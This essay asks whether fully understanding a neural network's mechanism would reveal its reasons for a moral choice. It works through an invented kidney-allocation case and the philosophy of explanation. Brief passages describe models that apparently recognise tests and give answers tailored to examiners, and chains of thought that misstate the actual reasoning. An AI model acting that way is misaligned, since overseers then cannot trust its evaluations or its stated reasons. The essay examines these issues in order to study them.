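# Explaining AI moral decisions: the explanatory gap, radical interpretation and the limits of mechanistic transparency

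## Neural networks, interpretability and the question of a model's reasons

People now get advice from neural networks on moral questions, including grave ones such as who should receive a scarce organ, although no programmer writes down the considerations behind the networks' answers. Researchers can record every number such a network computes, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by its internal parts and their causal relations. Philosophers have been asking for much longer what it takes to know someone's reasons for acting. Both inquiries bear on whether completely understanding a network's mechanism would amount to knowing why it made a moral decision, in the sense in which people ask each other for their reasons.

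An invented case makes the problem definite. A hospital asks a language model which of two patients should get the one available kidney. The hospital's message describes Patient A as a young woman of 32 and Patient B as a man of 61. Both match the organ medically, and both have waited equally long. The model recommends Patient A and adds a sentence: she will gain more years of life from the transplant. That is a sensible thing to write, and it is probably true. But at least four accounts of what drove the choice fit everything the hospital can see:

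- The model estimated how long each patient would live with the new kidney, and the larger gain settled the matter.
- Training left an association between the word "young" and favorable verdicts. The word tipped the output, and the remark about years of life came afterwards.
- The model's training text included an allocation guideline that appeared to favor younger recipients, and the model deferred to it.
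- The model suspected that someone was testing its ethics and gave the answer it expected the examiners to approve.

Research on real models makes these hard to dismiss. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put pairs of patients to nine language models and compared the choices with those of human respondents. The models gave more weight than people did to outcomes such as expected years gained, which suits the life-years account. Yet two of the nine, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, favored the younger patient whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. A calculation of years ought to be sensitive to a history of cancer and five drinks a day. (The younger patients were 30 and the older ones 70, so the calculation might have come out the same way regardless.)

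The word "young" may also be a cause. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes that a prompt's surface vocabulary determines which family of internal features leads, but it presents this only as a hypothesis and acknowledges rival explanations.

In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three models rank real candidates from the US transplant register. The models' written rationales often cited time on the waiting list or distance from the donated kidney, which read like items from an allocation policy. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network designs such policies in the United States (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*), and a model could easily have absorbed its documents in training. Unlike the influence of guidelines, a model's suspicion that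 it is being tested may leave no trace in its answer, so researchers have had to look for it inside the model.

### What is inside the model

A neural network is a very large arithmetic function built from simple units called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer of units. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples to bring the output closer to the desired one. For a language model, the desired output is at first the next word (or piece of a word) in a text, and later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer. Nobody enters a rule about kidneys at any point. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such systems produce a certain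 output for a given input.

The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, change. At any one layer they form a list thousands of entries long, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The hospital's message produces a particular sequence of these points, and the network then recommends Patient A.

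Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language before the final answer. Because each written word goes back into the network as input, these steps can affect the result. In the kidney case, the model might first write out rough survival estimates for both patients. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that chains of thought are often inaccurate records of the internal process and likely to leave much of it out. Extra reasoning can also change a model's judgments without a matching change in its decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave models cases in which a patient's own behavior had contributed to the need for a kidney. With extended thinking, most model families held patients more responsible, as people do, but their allocations, if anything, moved further toward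 choosing at random.

Researchers use a small set of tools to look beyond the text a model produces, and most of these tools work with features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to something a person can name, such as youth or kidneys. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen feature in a network's activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. Averaging their activations over many texts about cats gives something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and later activations can be checked for closeness to that direction. A probe for "this patient will gain more years" might work very well on the kidney case. That would show that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

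A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to find features without anyone choosing them in advance. It learns to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where every *d* is a fixed direction and every *f* is the strength of one feature. Training penalizes it for using more than a few nonzero strengths at once, which pushes each direction toward a single recognizable meaning. The largest sparse autoencoder in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the units seemed interpretable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that how such features relate to human concepts is still an open question.

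A circuit is a small part of the network that reproduces some piece of the whole model's behavior (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026). In the kidney case, researchers would want to find the path from the two ages, or from the word "young", to the recommendation.

Steering adds a chosen direction *d* to the activations *h* to see how the output changes. The activations become *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge. An obvious experiment would be to turn down a "young" feature and see whether the recommendation flips to Patient B.

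Researchers disagree about how fully neural networks can be interpreted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the common view that networks rarely give one neuron to one concept and instead represent many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It adds that sparse autoencoders may split one concept over several features or merge several concepts into one. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. One much-cited neuron fired at both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it detects pointed things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023. The blogger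 thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but partly overstated, and cautions that the two percentages measure different things. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that the work guarantees a complete picture, since neurons with innocent meanings could do something quite different in combination. The dispute matters a great deal in practice but less to the philosophical problem, which assumes complete understanding from the start.

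Some newer methods translate activations into sentences, which provide evidence on whether models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two trained copies of a model. One turns an activation into a short text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards texts that allow an accurate rebuilding. With this method Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 16% of cases on one coding-safety test, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use. The translations can be wrong, and some invent details that were never in the conversation, so a single one proves little. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that a linear probe also detected awareness of being tested in the model Claude Mythos,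 between 8% and 17% of the time. These findings matter for tidy moral dilemmas, such as one about two strangers and one kidney, because they look very much like test questions.

### Kinds of interpretability

The word "interpretability" covers several different projects, which Chalmers distinguishes most broadly by audience. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially users and others affected by a system's decisions, while interpretability, in the narrower sense, is explanation for theorists. Patient B, who did not get the kidney, wants to know why in plain words. A diagram of circuits would be useless to him, though it might be exactly what a researcher needs. Keswani and colleagues instead use "interpretability" for models whose decision process people can understand and evaluate, and "explainability" for explanations constructed after the fact.

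Chalmers separates behavioral interpretability, which studies only inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability. Dickerson and colleagues used the behavioral approach when they built eight patient profiles from age, drinking habits and general health and tested each model on all 28 pairings. The same approach would help considerably with the invented case. Suppose Patient A also had an illness that cut her expected gain below Patient B's. If the model switched to Patient B, the life-years explanation would become more plausible than the explanation that the model was responding to the word "young". Deleting "young" while leaving the age in place would test that association more directly. The weakness of these experiments is that they show what the model does in altered cases, and a model that treats one case as a likely test may treat every variant the same way.

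Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals, and Chalmers divides it further into algorithmic and representational interpretability. Algorithmic interpretability studies what procedure the network is running, and includes most research on circuits. Representational interpretability studies what the network's internal states stand for. In the kidney case, an algorithmic finding might be that a group of units compares two quantities and passes the larger one forward. Whether those quantities stand for ages or for remaining years of life is a representational question, and the choice between two of the rival accounts could depend on the answer.

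Chalmers cares most about the last division, which separates representational interpretability into conceptual and propositional kinds. Conceptual interpretability identifies the concepts a system is using. Propositional interpretability identifies its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. A list of active concepts is not enough to identify these attitudes. If "Patient A", "more" and "years of life" are all active, the network may be representing that she will gain more years or that she will not. Chalmers gives the example of the concepts *kill* and *humans*, which are active both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to.

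Explaining a model's recommendation requires knowing its attitude toward a proposition as well as the proposition itself. The model could believe that Patient A will live longer, aim to bring this about, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument, and each attitude would play a different part in the explanation. Most sparse autoencoder features correspond to concepts rather than to propositions or attitudes toward them, and some may not correspond to concepts at all. For example, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user might mark a habit of flattery in a model that has no concept of flattery. Chalmers's long-term aim for the field is a running record of a system's attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

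### Reasons, and the exact question

Explaining an action by beliefs and goals involves reasons, and philosophers distinguish kinds of reasons that everyday talk blurs. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A stated reason is the one a person or model gives when asked, which may not be the motivating one.

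The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference between normative and motivating reasons with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. If a corrupt minister introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason, though she would presumably cite obesity in public. The entry also describes reasons that explain an action without favoring it or having motivated the agent.

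The model's stated reason, that Patient A will gain more years of life, could likewise be a good normative reason to choose her even if the model never estimated anyone's years. If the association with "young" produced the choice, it would explain the output without counting in favor of choosing her, and it would be strange to call it a consideration in light of which the model chose. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have motivating reasons at all. Anthropic already lists detecting cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is actually doing among the aims of its interpretability work.

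Suppose someone knew and understood all the computational facts about the model: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Would that person know why it chose Patient A?

The algorithmic facts are easier to know for an AI system than for a human brain. A company can store a model's weights and record its activations, and Chalmers thinks near-full knowledge of these facts is within reach for AI systems but not for brains. Understanding the facts is harder, because it requires grasping what each part does and how the parts together produce the output. A network is mechanistically transparent when someone both knows and understands these facts about it.

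Asking why a model gave an answer can mean asking what caused the output or which consideration the model acted on. Anyone who understood a transparent network should be able to identify the causes, including whether the output depended on the word "young". Chalmers gives grounds for doubting that this understanding would also reveal the consideration. He allows that an algorithmic account might in principle predict everything a system does, but maintains that it would still not explain why the system did it. Someone could trace a number that rises with Patient A's youth all the way to the answer and still have to determine what the number represents.

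The facts inside the computer may not be enough to settle what a model's reasons are. Chalmers says an interpreter may also need relevant facts about the environment, because on the leading theories of mental content, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. This could matter for the guideline account, because an internal pattern that favors younger patients counts as deference to a particular allocation policy only if it is suitably connected to that policy, which is outside the network.

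## The explanatory gap: experience, content and justification

An explanatory gap is a question that stays open even after a full description of the underlying mechanism. The term comes from the philosophy of consciousness. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) used it for the difficulty of explaining how pain feels by describing what happens in the nerves. Whether a similar gap separates a model's mechanism from its reasons depends on what creates the gap for pain.

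### Heat and pain

Levine compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber. Philosophers use C-fiber firing as a stand-in for whatever physical state turns out to go with pain. Both statements may be true, yet both feel as though they might have been false. The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that identities of this sort, if true, could not have been false, so the feeling needs another explanation. In the case of heat, someone who seems to imagine it without moving molecules is really imagining something else that warms the skin and makes mercury expand. This kind of explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not C-fiber firing.

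Levine draws a weaker conclusion, and reaches it by asking what each statement explains:

1. Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it does, such as warming skin and making mercury expand. This causal role exhausts the ordinary notion of heat.
2. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules play that role, which leaves nothing about heat to explain.
3. Pain has a causal role too: it warns of damage and makes people pull away. The firing of C-fibers could explain how it does this.
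4. The ordinary notion of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibers makes it intelligible that their firing should feel that way.
5. So someone who knows the mechanism still has a question about pain, and no matching question about heat.

This is a conclusion about what people can understand. Levine does not infer that pain is non-physical, and he grants that his argument cannot refute materialism, the view that everything is physical. But he thinks the gap is more troubling than an ordinary brute fact. Hardly anyone is bothered that the strength of gravity may not follow from any deeper law. Consciousness, however, appears only in highly organized systems, where a brute fact would be surprising.

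The explanatory gap remains if we describe a program instead of nerve fibers. Suppose pain is a functional state, defined by its inputs, outputs and links to other states. Levine borrows an example from Ned Block in which the entire nation of China realizes the functional description of pain, yet it seems possible that the nation would not be in pain. The same doubt applies to a neural network, since a complete account of its algorithm is a functional description.

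The gap also makes it hard in practice to tell whether physically different creatures feel pain. Aliens might behave just as people do when hurt, but have hydraulic nervous systems in which "D-valves" open where human C-fibers would fire. Pain might be C-fiber firing alone, or it might be either C-fiber firing or D-valve opening. If scientists understood why C-fiber firing hurts, they could check whether the valves had the property responsible. Levine sees no evidence that could decide between the two views without that understanding.

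### Leibniz's mill

The best-known ancestor of this argument is in Leibniz's *Monadology*, begun in 1714. Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to something simple, without parts, and not to a machine.

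Duncan notes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that some readers think the argument starts from inexplicability and others think it starts from the unity of the thinking subject. If it rests on inexplicability alone, it is clearly weak, because a visitor to a real mill who had never heard of flour would see only turning wheels and rubbing stones, even though the mechanism completely explains the grinding. Levine's version is harder to dismiss because he grants the visitor a full understanding of what the parts do.

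Leibniz's question is also wider than Levine's. Leibniz defines a perception as a passing state that *represents* many things in one. He separates perception from consciousness, and criticizes the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions of which people are unaware. So his mill example raises the question of how parts that push on each other could represent anything, as well as how they could give rise to feeling.

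### Three gaps in the kidney case

People who doubt that a mechanism can reveal a model's reasons may have any of three gaps in mind: between the mechanism and experience, between the mechanism and what its states are about, or between what moved the agent and whether it was a good reason. To see the difference, suppose again that a researcher fully understands the network that chose Patient A over Patient B.

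The researcher could still ask whether the model feels anything as it turns Patient B down. If Levine is right, no fact about weights and activations would explain the answer, and this is the experience gap. Patient B might care about the answer, but the hospital probably doesn't need it to learn the model's reason. A human doctor might choose Patient A because she would gain more years, and that could be the doctor's reason whether the doctor felt anguish or nothing at all.

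The content gap is much closer to the hospital's question. A number that rises with Patient A's youth could stand for youth itself, remaining years of life or the answer examiners would approve of, and each would give the model a different reason for its decision. Chalmers considers beliefs and desires central to how people explain what others do. If he is right, an explanation that stops at the number leaves out the beliefs and desires people were asking about.

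Suppose the researcher also establishes that the model estimated the years each patient would gain and acted on the difference. We can still ask whether that was a good reason. Patient B has waited just as long, and he may think that a fair hospital would toss a coin. This is the justification gap, which further study of the network will not close.

The justification gap does not depend on experience. The hospital could replace the model with a printed table that awards points for expected years gained. Nobody thinks a table feels anything, and anyone can read what its entries mean, but people could still argue about whether the points are fair.

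Philosophers disagree more about whether the content gap can exist without the experience gap. A sleeping surgeon still believes that kidneys filter blood, and we can ask what in her brain makes this a belief about kidneys without asking how anything feels to her. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses two families of theories on which belief needs no experience. On dispositional theories that leave feelings out, believing something means being disposed to behave in certain ways. On interpretationist theories, it means being a system whose behavior makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett avoid counting thermometers as believers by requiring that talk of beliefs explain the system *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The paper concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable theory of these kinds.

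The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees, because he holds that a system determinately believes something only if it has experiences. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to what a model without experience believes about Patient A. A hedonic theory of desire, which ties desire to pleasure, raises a similar problem for attributing goals to the model. *AI Wellbeing* answers the hedonic theory with a conceivable agent who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. This reply is fair and well suited to moral decisions, but someone already convinced of the hedonic theory could deny that such an agent really *desires* anything.

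### Davidson's argument from rationality

The classic argument that physical knowledge cannot deliver beliefs and reasons owes nothing to feelings. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, a paper of 1970, begins with three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. Whoever sank the battleship *Bismarck* did so partly because of what they saw, calculated and decided.
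- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law with no exceptions.
- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

These look inconsistent, because if a decision causes a movement, and causes require laws, there ought to be a law about decisions. Davidson answers that a law covers an event only under some description. The same event can be a surgeon's decision and a pattern of activity in her brain, and the strict law may mention only the brain activity. If the decision caused something physical, a strict law covers it. No strict law uses mental terms, so this one must use physical terms. The decision must therefore have a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

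Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because mental events, under their mental descriptions, obey no strict laws. The mental still depends on the physical, since two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that there are no strict laws about the mental. Davidson begins his case for this claim with a failed definition, on which believing there is life on Mars is just being disposed to answer "Yes" when asked whether there is. The definition works only if the person understands English and takes the sounds as a question. Each repair adds another mental condition, so we cannot identify beliefs one at a time from behavior.

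Beliefs have to fit rationally with other beliefs, wishes and intentions. An interpreter has to find the person largely consistent and largely right (the principle of charity), and be ready to revise any attribution as more evidence comes in. Physical descriptions have to meet different standards, which have nothing to do with whether anyone is being reasonable. For example, nobody could measure length unless "longer than" were transitive, meaning that if *a* is longer than *b*, and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* must be longer than *c*.

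If a strict law connected mental and physical descriptions, a brain measurement alone would determine what someone believed, even if everything else she said and did made the attribution absurd. Davidson thinks that anyone who accepted such a law would no longer be talking about beliefs, so there can be no such law.

In the kidney case, Davidson's view allows the model's choice to be nothing more than a computation, but it rules out a strict law linking any pattern of activations to the belief that Patient A will gain more years. Davidson writes that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not thereby be able to predict or explain a single mental event "so described", that is, described in mental terms.

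This limits interpretability research less than it seems to. Davidson accepts rough generalizations that connect the mental and the physical, and regards them as good evidence about particular cases. A probe that correctly detected a belief about life-years 95 times out of 100 would rely on such a generalization and would be very useful. He also allows that a long, uninstructive physical description might happen to fit every event of a given mental type. He denies only that anyone would have reason to treat the match as a law.

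The argument is also looser than its layout suggests. Davidson admits that nothing he can say about irreducibility "deserves to be called a proof", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes his support for the crucial principle as "loose ruminations" on rationality. Davidson was also writing about people. A company can run copies of a network on as many altered cases as it likes, which gives an interpreter far more evidence than anyone has about another person. On Davidson's view, though, the interpreter would still have to judge this evidence by how coherent it is.

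### The space of reasons and the space of laws

Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, had already drawn a similar contrast for knowledge. Sellars argues that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. A device that produces the words "This is green" whenever a green object is in front of it might be perfectly reliable, but for Sellars its reports would not express knowledge unless whoever made them also knew that such reports are reliable signs of green things.

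McDowell (1998) argues in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality* that Sellars and Davidson make much the same point about two ways of understanding something. The natural sciences fit an event into a pattern of regularities, while people make sense of one another by fitting an action into the life of an agent who tries to think and act as reason requires. "The output was Patient A because this sum exceeded that one" is an explanation of the first kind. "It chose Patient A because she would gain more years" is of the second kind and is open to a different sort of challenge. One could object that 61-year-olds do better after transplants than the model assumed, or that years gained should not decide the matter.

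McDowell disagrees with Davidson on one issue. Davidson links his argument to W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. If that means no fact settles which interpretation is correct, statements about minds begin to look less factual than statements about molecules. McDowell rejects this, and holds that making sense of people is a way of finding out how things are. He also thinks reasons are part of nature. In *Reason and Nature* (2000), he says that people enter the space of reasons by learning a language, which gives them a "second nature" that is still nature. His contrast therefore does not by itself show that a machine cannot have reasons. It does imply that even a complete list of the machine's regularities would not yet state what those reasons are.

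### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can respond to the content gap with Levine's own test. Explaining the causal role of heat leaves nothing more to explain, because that role is all the ordinary notion of heat includes, and belief may be like heat. Believing that Patient A will gain more years might be having a state that evidence about age and health produces, that weakens on news of a serious illness, and that leads to recommending her when combined with the aim of saving as many years as possible. If so, a researcher who found the state with that role would have found the belief. Pain resists this treatment because it has a feel as well as a role, but beliefs do not obviously have a feel. For example, few people would object that an account of someone's belief about a bus timetable omits what the belief feels like.

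This strong reply shrinks the content gap a good deal. A state that represents youth and one that represents remaining years of life play different roles, because a serious illness would affect only the second. Anyone who fully understood the network could tell which role a state plays.

However, the role just described mentions evidence and aims, and Davidson thought no list of non-mental conditions could replace such words. A functionalist may reply that the description can harmlessly use mental words as long as some set of computational states fits the whole of it. But real networks will probably fit only roughly. Suppose the state weakens when the input mentions cancer but not when it mentions heavy drinking. It could be an imperfect belief about years of life, or a response to youth with an exception for cancer. Someone has to judge which reading makes better sense of the model overall,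 and that judgment again involves considerations of rationality. The remaining content gap is a problem of judging fit, unlike the mystery Levine found in pain.

Some functionalists treat pain the same way. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) describes the view that the concept of pain is the concept of something that injury typically causes and that typically causes avoidance and saying "ouch". On this view there is no experience gap, but its defenders must still explain why there seems to be one.

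### The phenomenal concept strategy

Other materialists accept the experience gap but attribute it to the concepts people use to think about their own experiences. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) describes several versions of this strategy before arguing against it. Brian Loar compares a concept of an experience to the ability to recognize a type of cactus as "one of those" without any botanical theory. On David Papineau's version, the concept contains the experience itself, much as quotation marks contain a word. On either version, no amount of knowledge about nerves would give someone the concept, so people would find a gap even if pain were just a brain state.

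*The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, which defends the approach, adds that information in "intentional terms", or about what states represent, would not remove the explanatory gap about experience either. So a researcher who had closed the content gap by learning what every state of the network was about could still wonder whether the network felt anything.

Chalmers poses a dilemma about whatever special feature of human concepts supposedly explains the gap. Either we can conceive of creatures physically identical to humans that lack the feature, or we cannot. If we can, the feature has no physical explanation, so there is now a gap between the physical facts and the feature. If we cannot, then even zombies, which are physical duplicates of people without any experience, would have the feature. But zombies do not share our situation with regard to consciousness, so the feature cannot explain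 that situation. Murillo-Lara replies that Chalmers misidentifies why zombies do not share it. Balog argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the older arguments against physicalism, and that neither side is irrational to keep its position. Papineau (2011) attributes the impression of a gap solely to an intuitive conviction that materialism is false.

This dispute matters less for explaining a model's choice than its size might suggest. The strategy concerns concepts that people have through undergoing experiences. The concept of believing that Patient A will gain more years does not seem to be one of them, so the strategy offers little help with the content gap.

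### From "is" to "ought"

Neither reply addresses the justification gap, which has a different source. In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that writers on morality begin with statements about what *is* the case and then suddenly switch to sentences that all contain an *ought*. He points out that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and asks how anyone can deduce it from statements entirely different from it.

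The sentence that the model gave the hospital raises the same question. Patient A will gain more years of life, but it does not follow that she ought to get the kidney. The inference needs a further premise, such as that a kidney ought to go to whoever will gain the most years from it. The researcher might find that the network is strongly disposed to act on that premise. The training records might show that people rewarded answers of this sort, and a survey might show that most of the public agrees. These are all facts about what is the case, and the premise does not follow from any of them.

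Defining "ought" as "would save the most years of life" would make the step an ordinary deduction, but the dispute would then be about whether the word means that. A doctor who thinks the sickest patient ought to come first does not seem to have misunderstood the word. Davidson lists such definitions among philosophy's defeats, along with definitions of mental terms by behavior. He also uses morality as his model for how the mental can depend on the physical without reducing to it.

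Hume also concluded that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue. One can accept his point about deduction without accepting this conclusion, because there may still be good arguments for the missing premise. Those arguments would be the same if a surgeon had made the choice. Her colleagues might know for certain that she chose on the basis of the years gained and still disagree about whether she should have. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) relies on this distinction in holding that justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, while explaining it requires motivating ones. To judge whether the model chose well, one has to argue about how kidneys should be allocated, for instance whether an equal wait gives Patient B an equal claim, or whether a man of 61 has already had more than his share of years.

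## Whether a mechanism can contain a higher-level explanation

On the functionalist view, a researcher who found a state with the right role in the network would have found the belief that Patient A will gain more years. This is possible only if the network's arithmetic can also be described accurately, and much more briefly, in terms of patients and years of life instead of activations. Biologists and engineers routinely rely on such higher-level descriptions. Philosophers have asked what makes them correct, and computer scientists have turned one of the answers into a test for neural networks.

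### Parts and their organization

A mechanistic explanation shows how the activities and arrangement of a system's parts produce some behavior of the whole. The heart pumps blood because its chambers contract in sequence and its valves stop the blood from flowing back. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a two-way test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change what the part does. If a valve stiffens, the heart pumps badly, and if the heart beats faster, the valve opens and shuts faster.

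Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex networks in this way, as biologists study organisms. They think tools that answer one narrow question at a time miss too much. For example, the image model CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the influential part of the picture correctly identifies the label, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label and not the fruit. Researchers found that some neurons inside CLIP respond to both pictures and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

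Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues began by sorting the neurons in its first five layers into families by what each responded to most strongly, such as color contrasts, lines or curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve neurons to the input. Detectors of tiny edge patterns feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, and these combine to detect curves.

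The neurons also responded to artificial curves, whatever their color or fill, which counts against the rival explanation that they recognized only a handful of particular curved objects. One member of the team then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the team's explanation, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters (mostly weights), but the team could describe what it does in a few English sentences.

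So at least one mechanism inside a neural network contains a good higher-level explanation. But curves are unusually easy to check, because anyone can draw one and see whether the neuron fires. A concept like "more years of life" is harder to check, because nobody can be as confident that a drawing shows only that concept.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why one might expect more cases like this. An equation and a starting point are enough to regenerate a long table of a swinging pendulum's positions. A network that does well on examples outside its training data must have learned regularities like the one this equation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network already contains an implicit explanation of its own behavior, which researchers can try to extract. They admit that compression alone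 isn't understanding, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it.

They also distinguish two ways an account can match a network. An account is *behaviorally* faithful if it produces the same outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A table listing the network's answer for every pair of patients would be behaviorally faithful but would explain nothing.

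The project depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. The curve circuit is only weak evidence for it, because the human visual system also detects edges and curves. A network's way of weighing one patient against another might be much stranger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that some behavior may come from memorized answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

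### Levels of explanation

In biology a "higher level" often means a larger whole: the heart is at a higher level than its valves. The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), used the word differently, for three ways of describing the same machine. Marr illustrated them with a cash register:

- The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and adding is right because, for example, the order in which a customer puts down the items should not change the bill.
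- The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and what steps it takes. A register might store prices as decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry the one.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, which could be gears or electronic circuits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level. Researchers already know essentially everything about that level, but the other two levels remain obscure. The reverse is usual in science, where people see the behavior and struggle to find the exact equations underneath.

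For the kidney decision, an algorithmic description might be that the network calculates a number for each patient and picks the patient with the larger one. A computational description would add that the numbers are expected years gained, and that comparing them serves the goal of saving as many years as possible. This "why" is harder to establish for a network than for a cash register, which was built to charge customers correctly. Nobody designed the network to compare years of life, so the goal would have to come from its training, the hospital or the model itself, and these sources might well imply different goals.

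Higher-level explanations may be useful even if the lowest level already determines every output. Hilary Putnam gave a famous example in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter, and a rigid square peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone could in principle deduce this from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because it hides the relevant information among irrelevant details. It is enough to know that the peg's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is too wide for the round hole. The same explanation covers pegs made of wood or steel.

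Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that Putnam had mistaken a preference for a fact about explanation. The geometric account covers more cases, the particle account gives more detail about this one, and which is better depends on what the person asking wants. Sober's objection is convincing for pegs, but a hospital that wants to know how the model will treat the next pair of patients has a good practical reason to prefer the account that covers more cases.

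Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described in 1990 how the two accounts can both be true. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. The glass cracked because particular molecules struck it hard enough to break a bond. It also cracked because the water was so hot that some molecule or other was almost certain to strike that hard. Jackson and Pettit call the explanation by temperature a program explanation. The temperature *programs* for the crack, as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics physically produce.

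An estimate of life-years could program for a recommendation in the same way. Many different activation patterns might carry the estimate that Patient A will gain more life-years, depending on how the hospital words its message, and any of them would lead the model to recommend Patient A. But an association with the word "young" could program for the same answer. Jackson and Pettit show what kind of explanation to look for, but researchers still have to find out which explanation is true.

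### Whether the higher level causes anything

Jackson and Pettit concede that the temperature does not itself break the glass. Jaegwon Kim thought that the same concession threatened the mind. His exclusion argument, which he set out most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), runs as follows when applied to the network:

1. The estimate depends on the activations, so it cannot change unless they do.
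2. The activations are enough, given the rest of the network, to produce the recommendation.
3. Apart from rare coincidences, such as two bullets striking a victim at the same moment, an event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, separate one.
4. The estimate is not the same thing as this activation pattern, because other patterns could carry it.
5. So the estimate does not cause the recommendation.

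If this is right, the explanation "it chose Patient A because she would gain more years" cites something that never affected the choice. Kim wanted to keep mental causes, so he preferred to reject the fourth step and identify a belief, in each kind of creature, with whatever physical state plays that belief's role in that creature.

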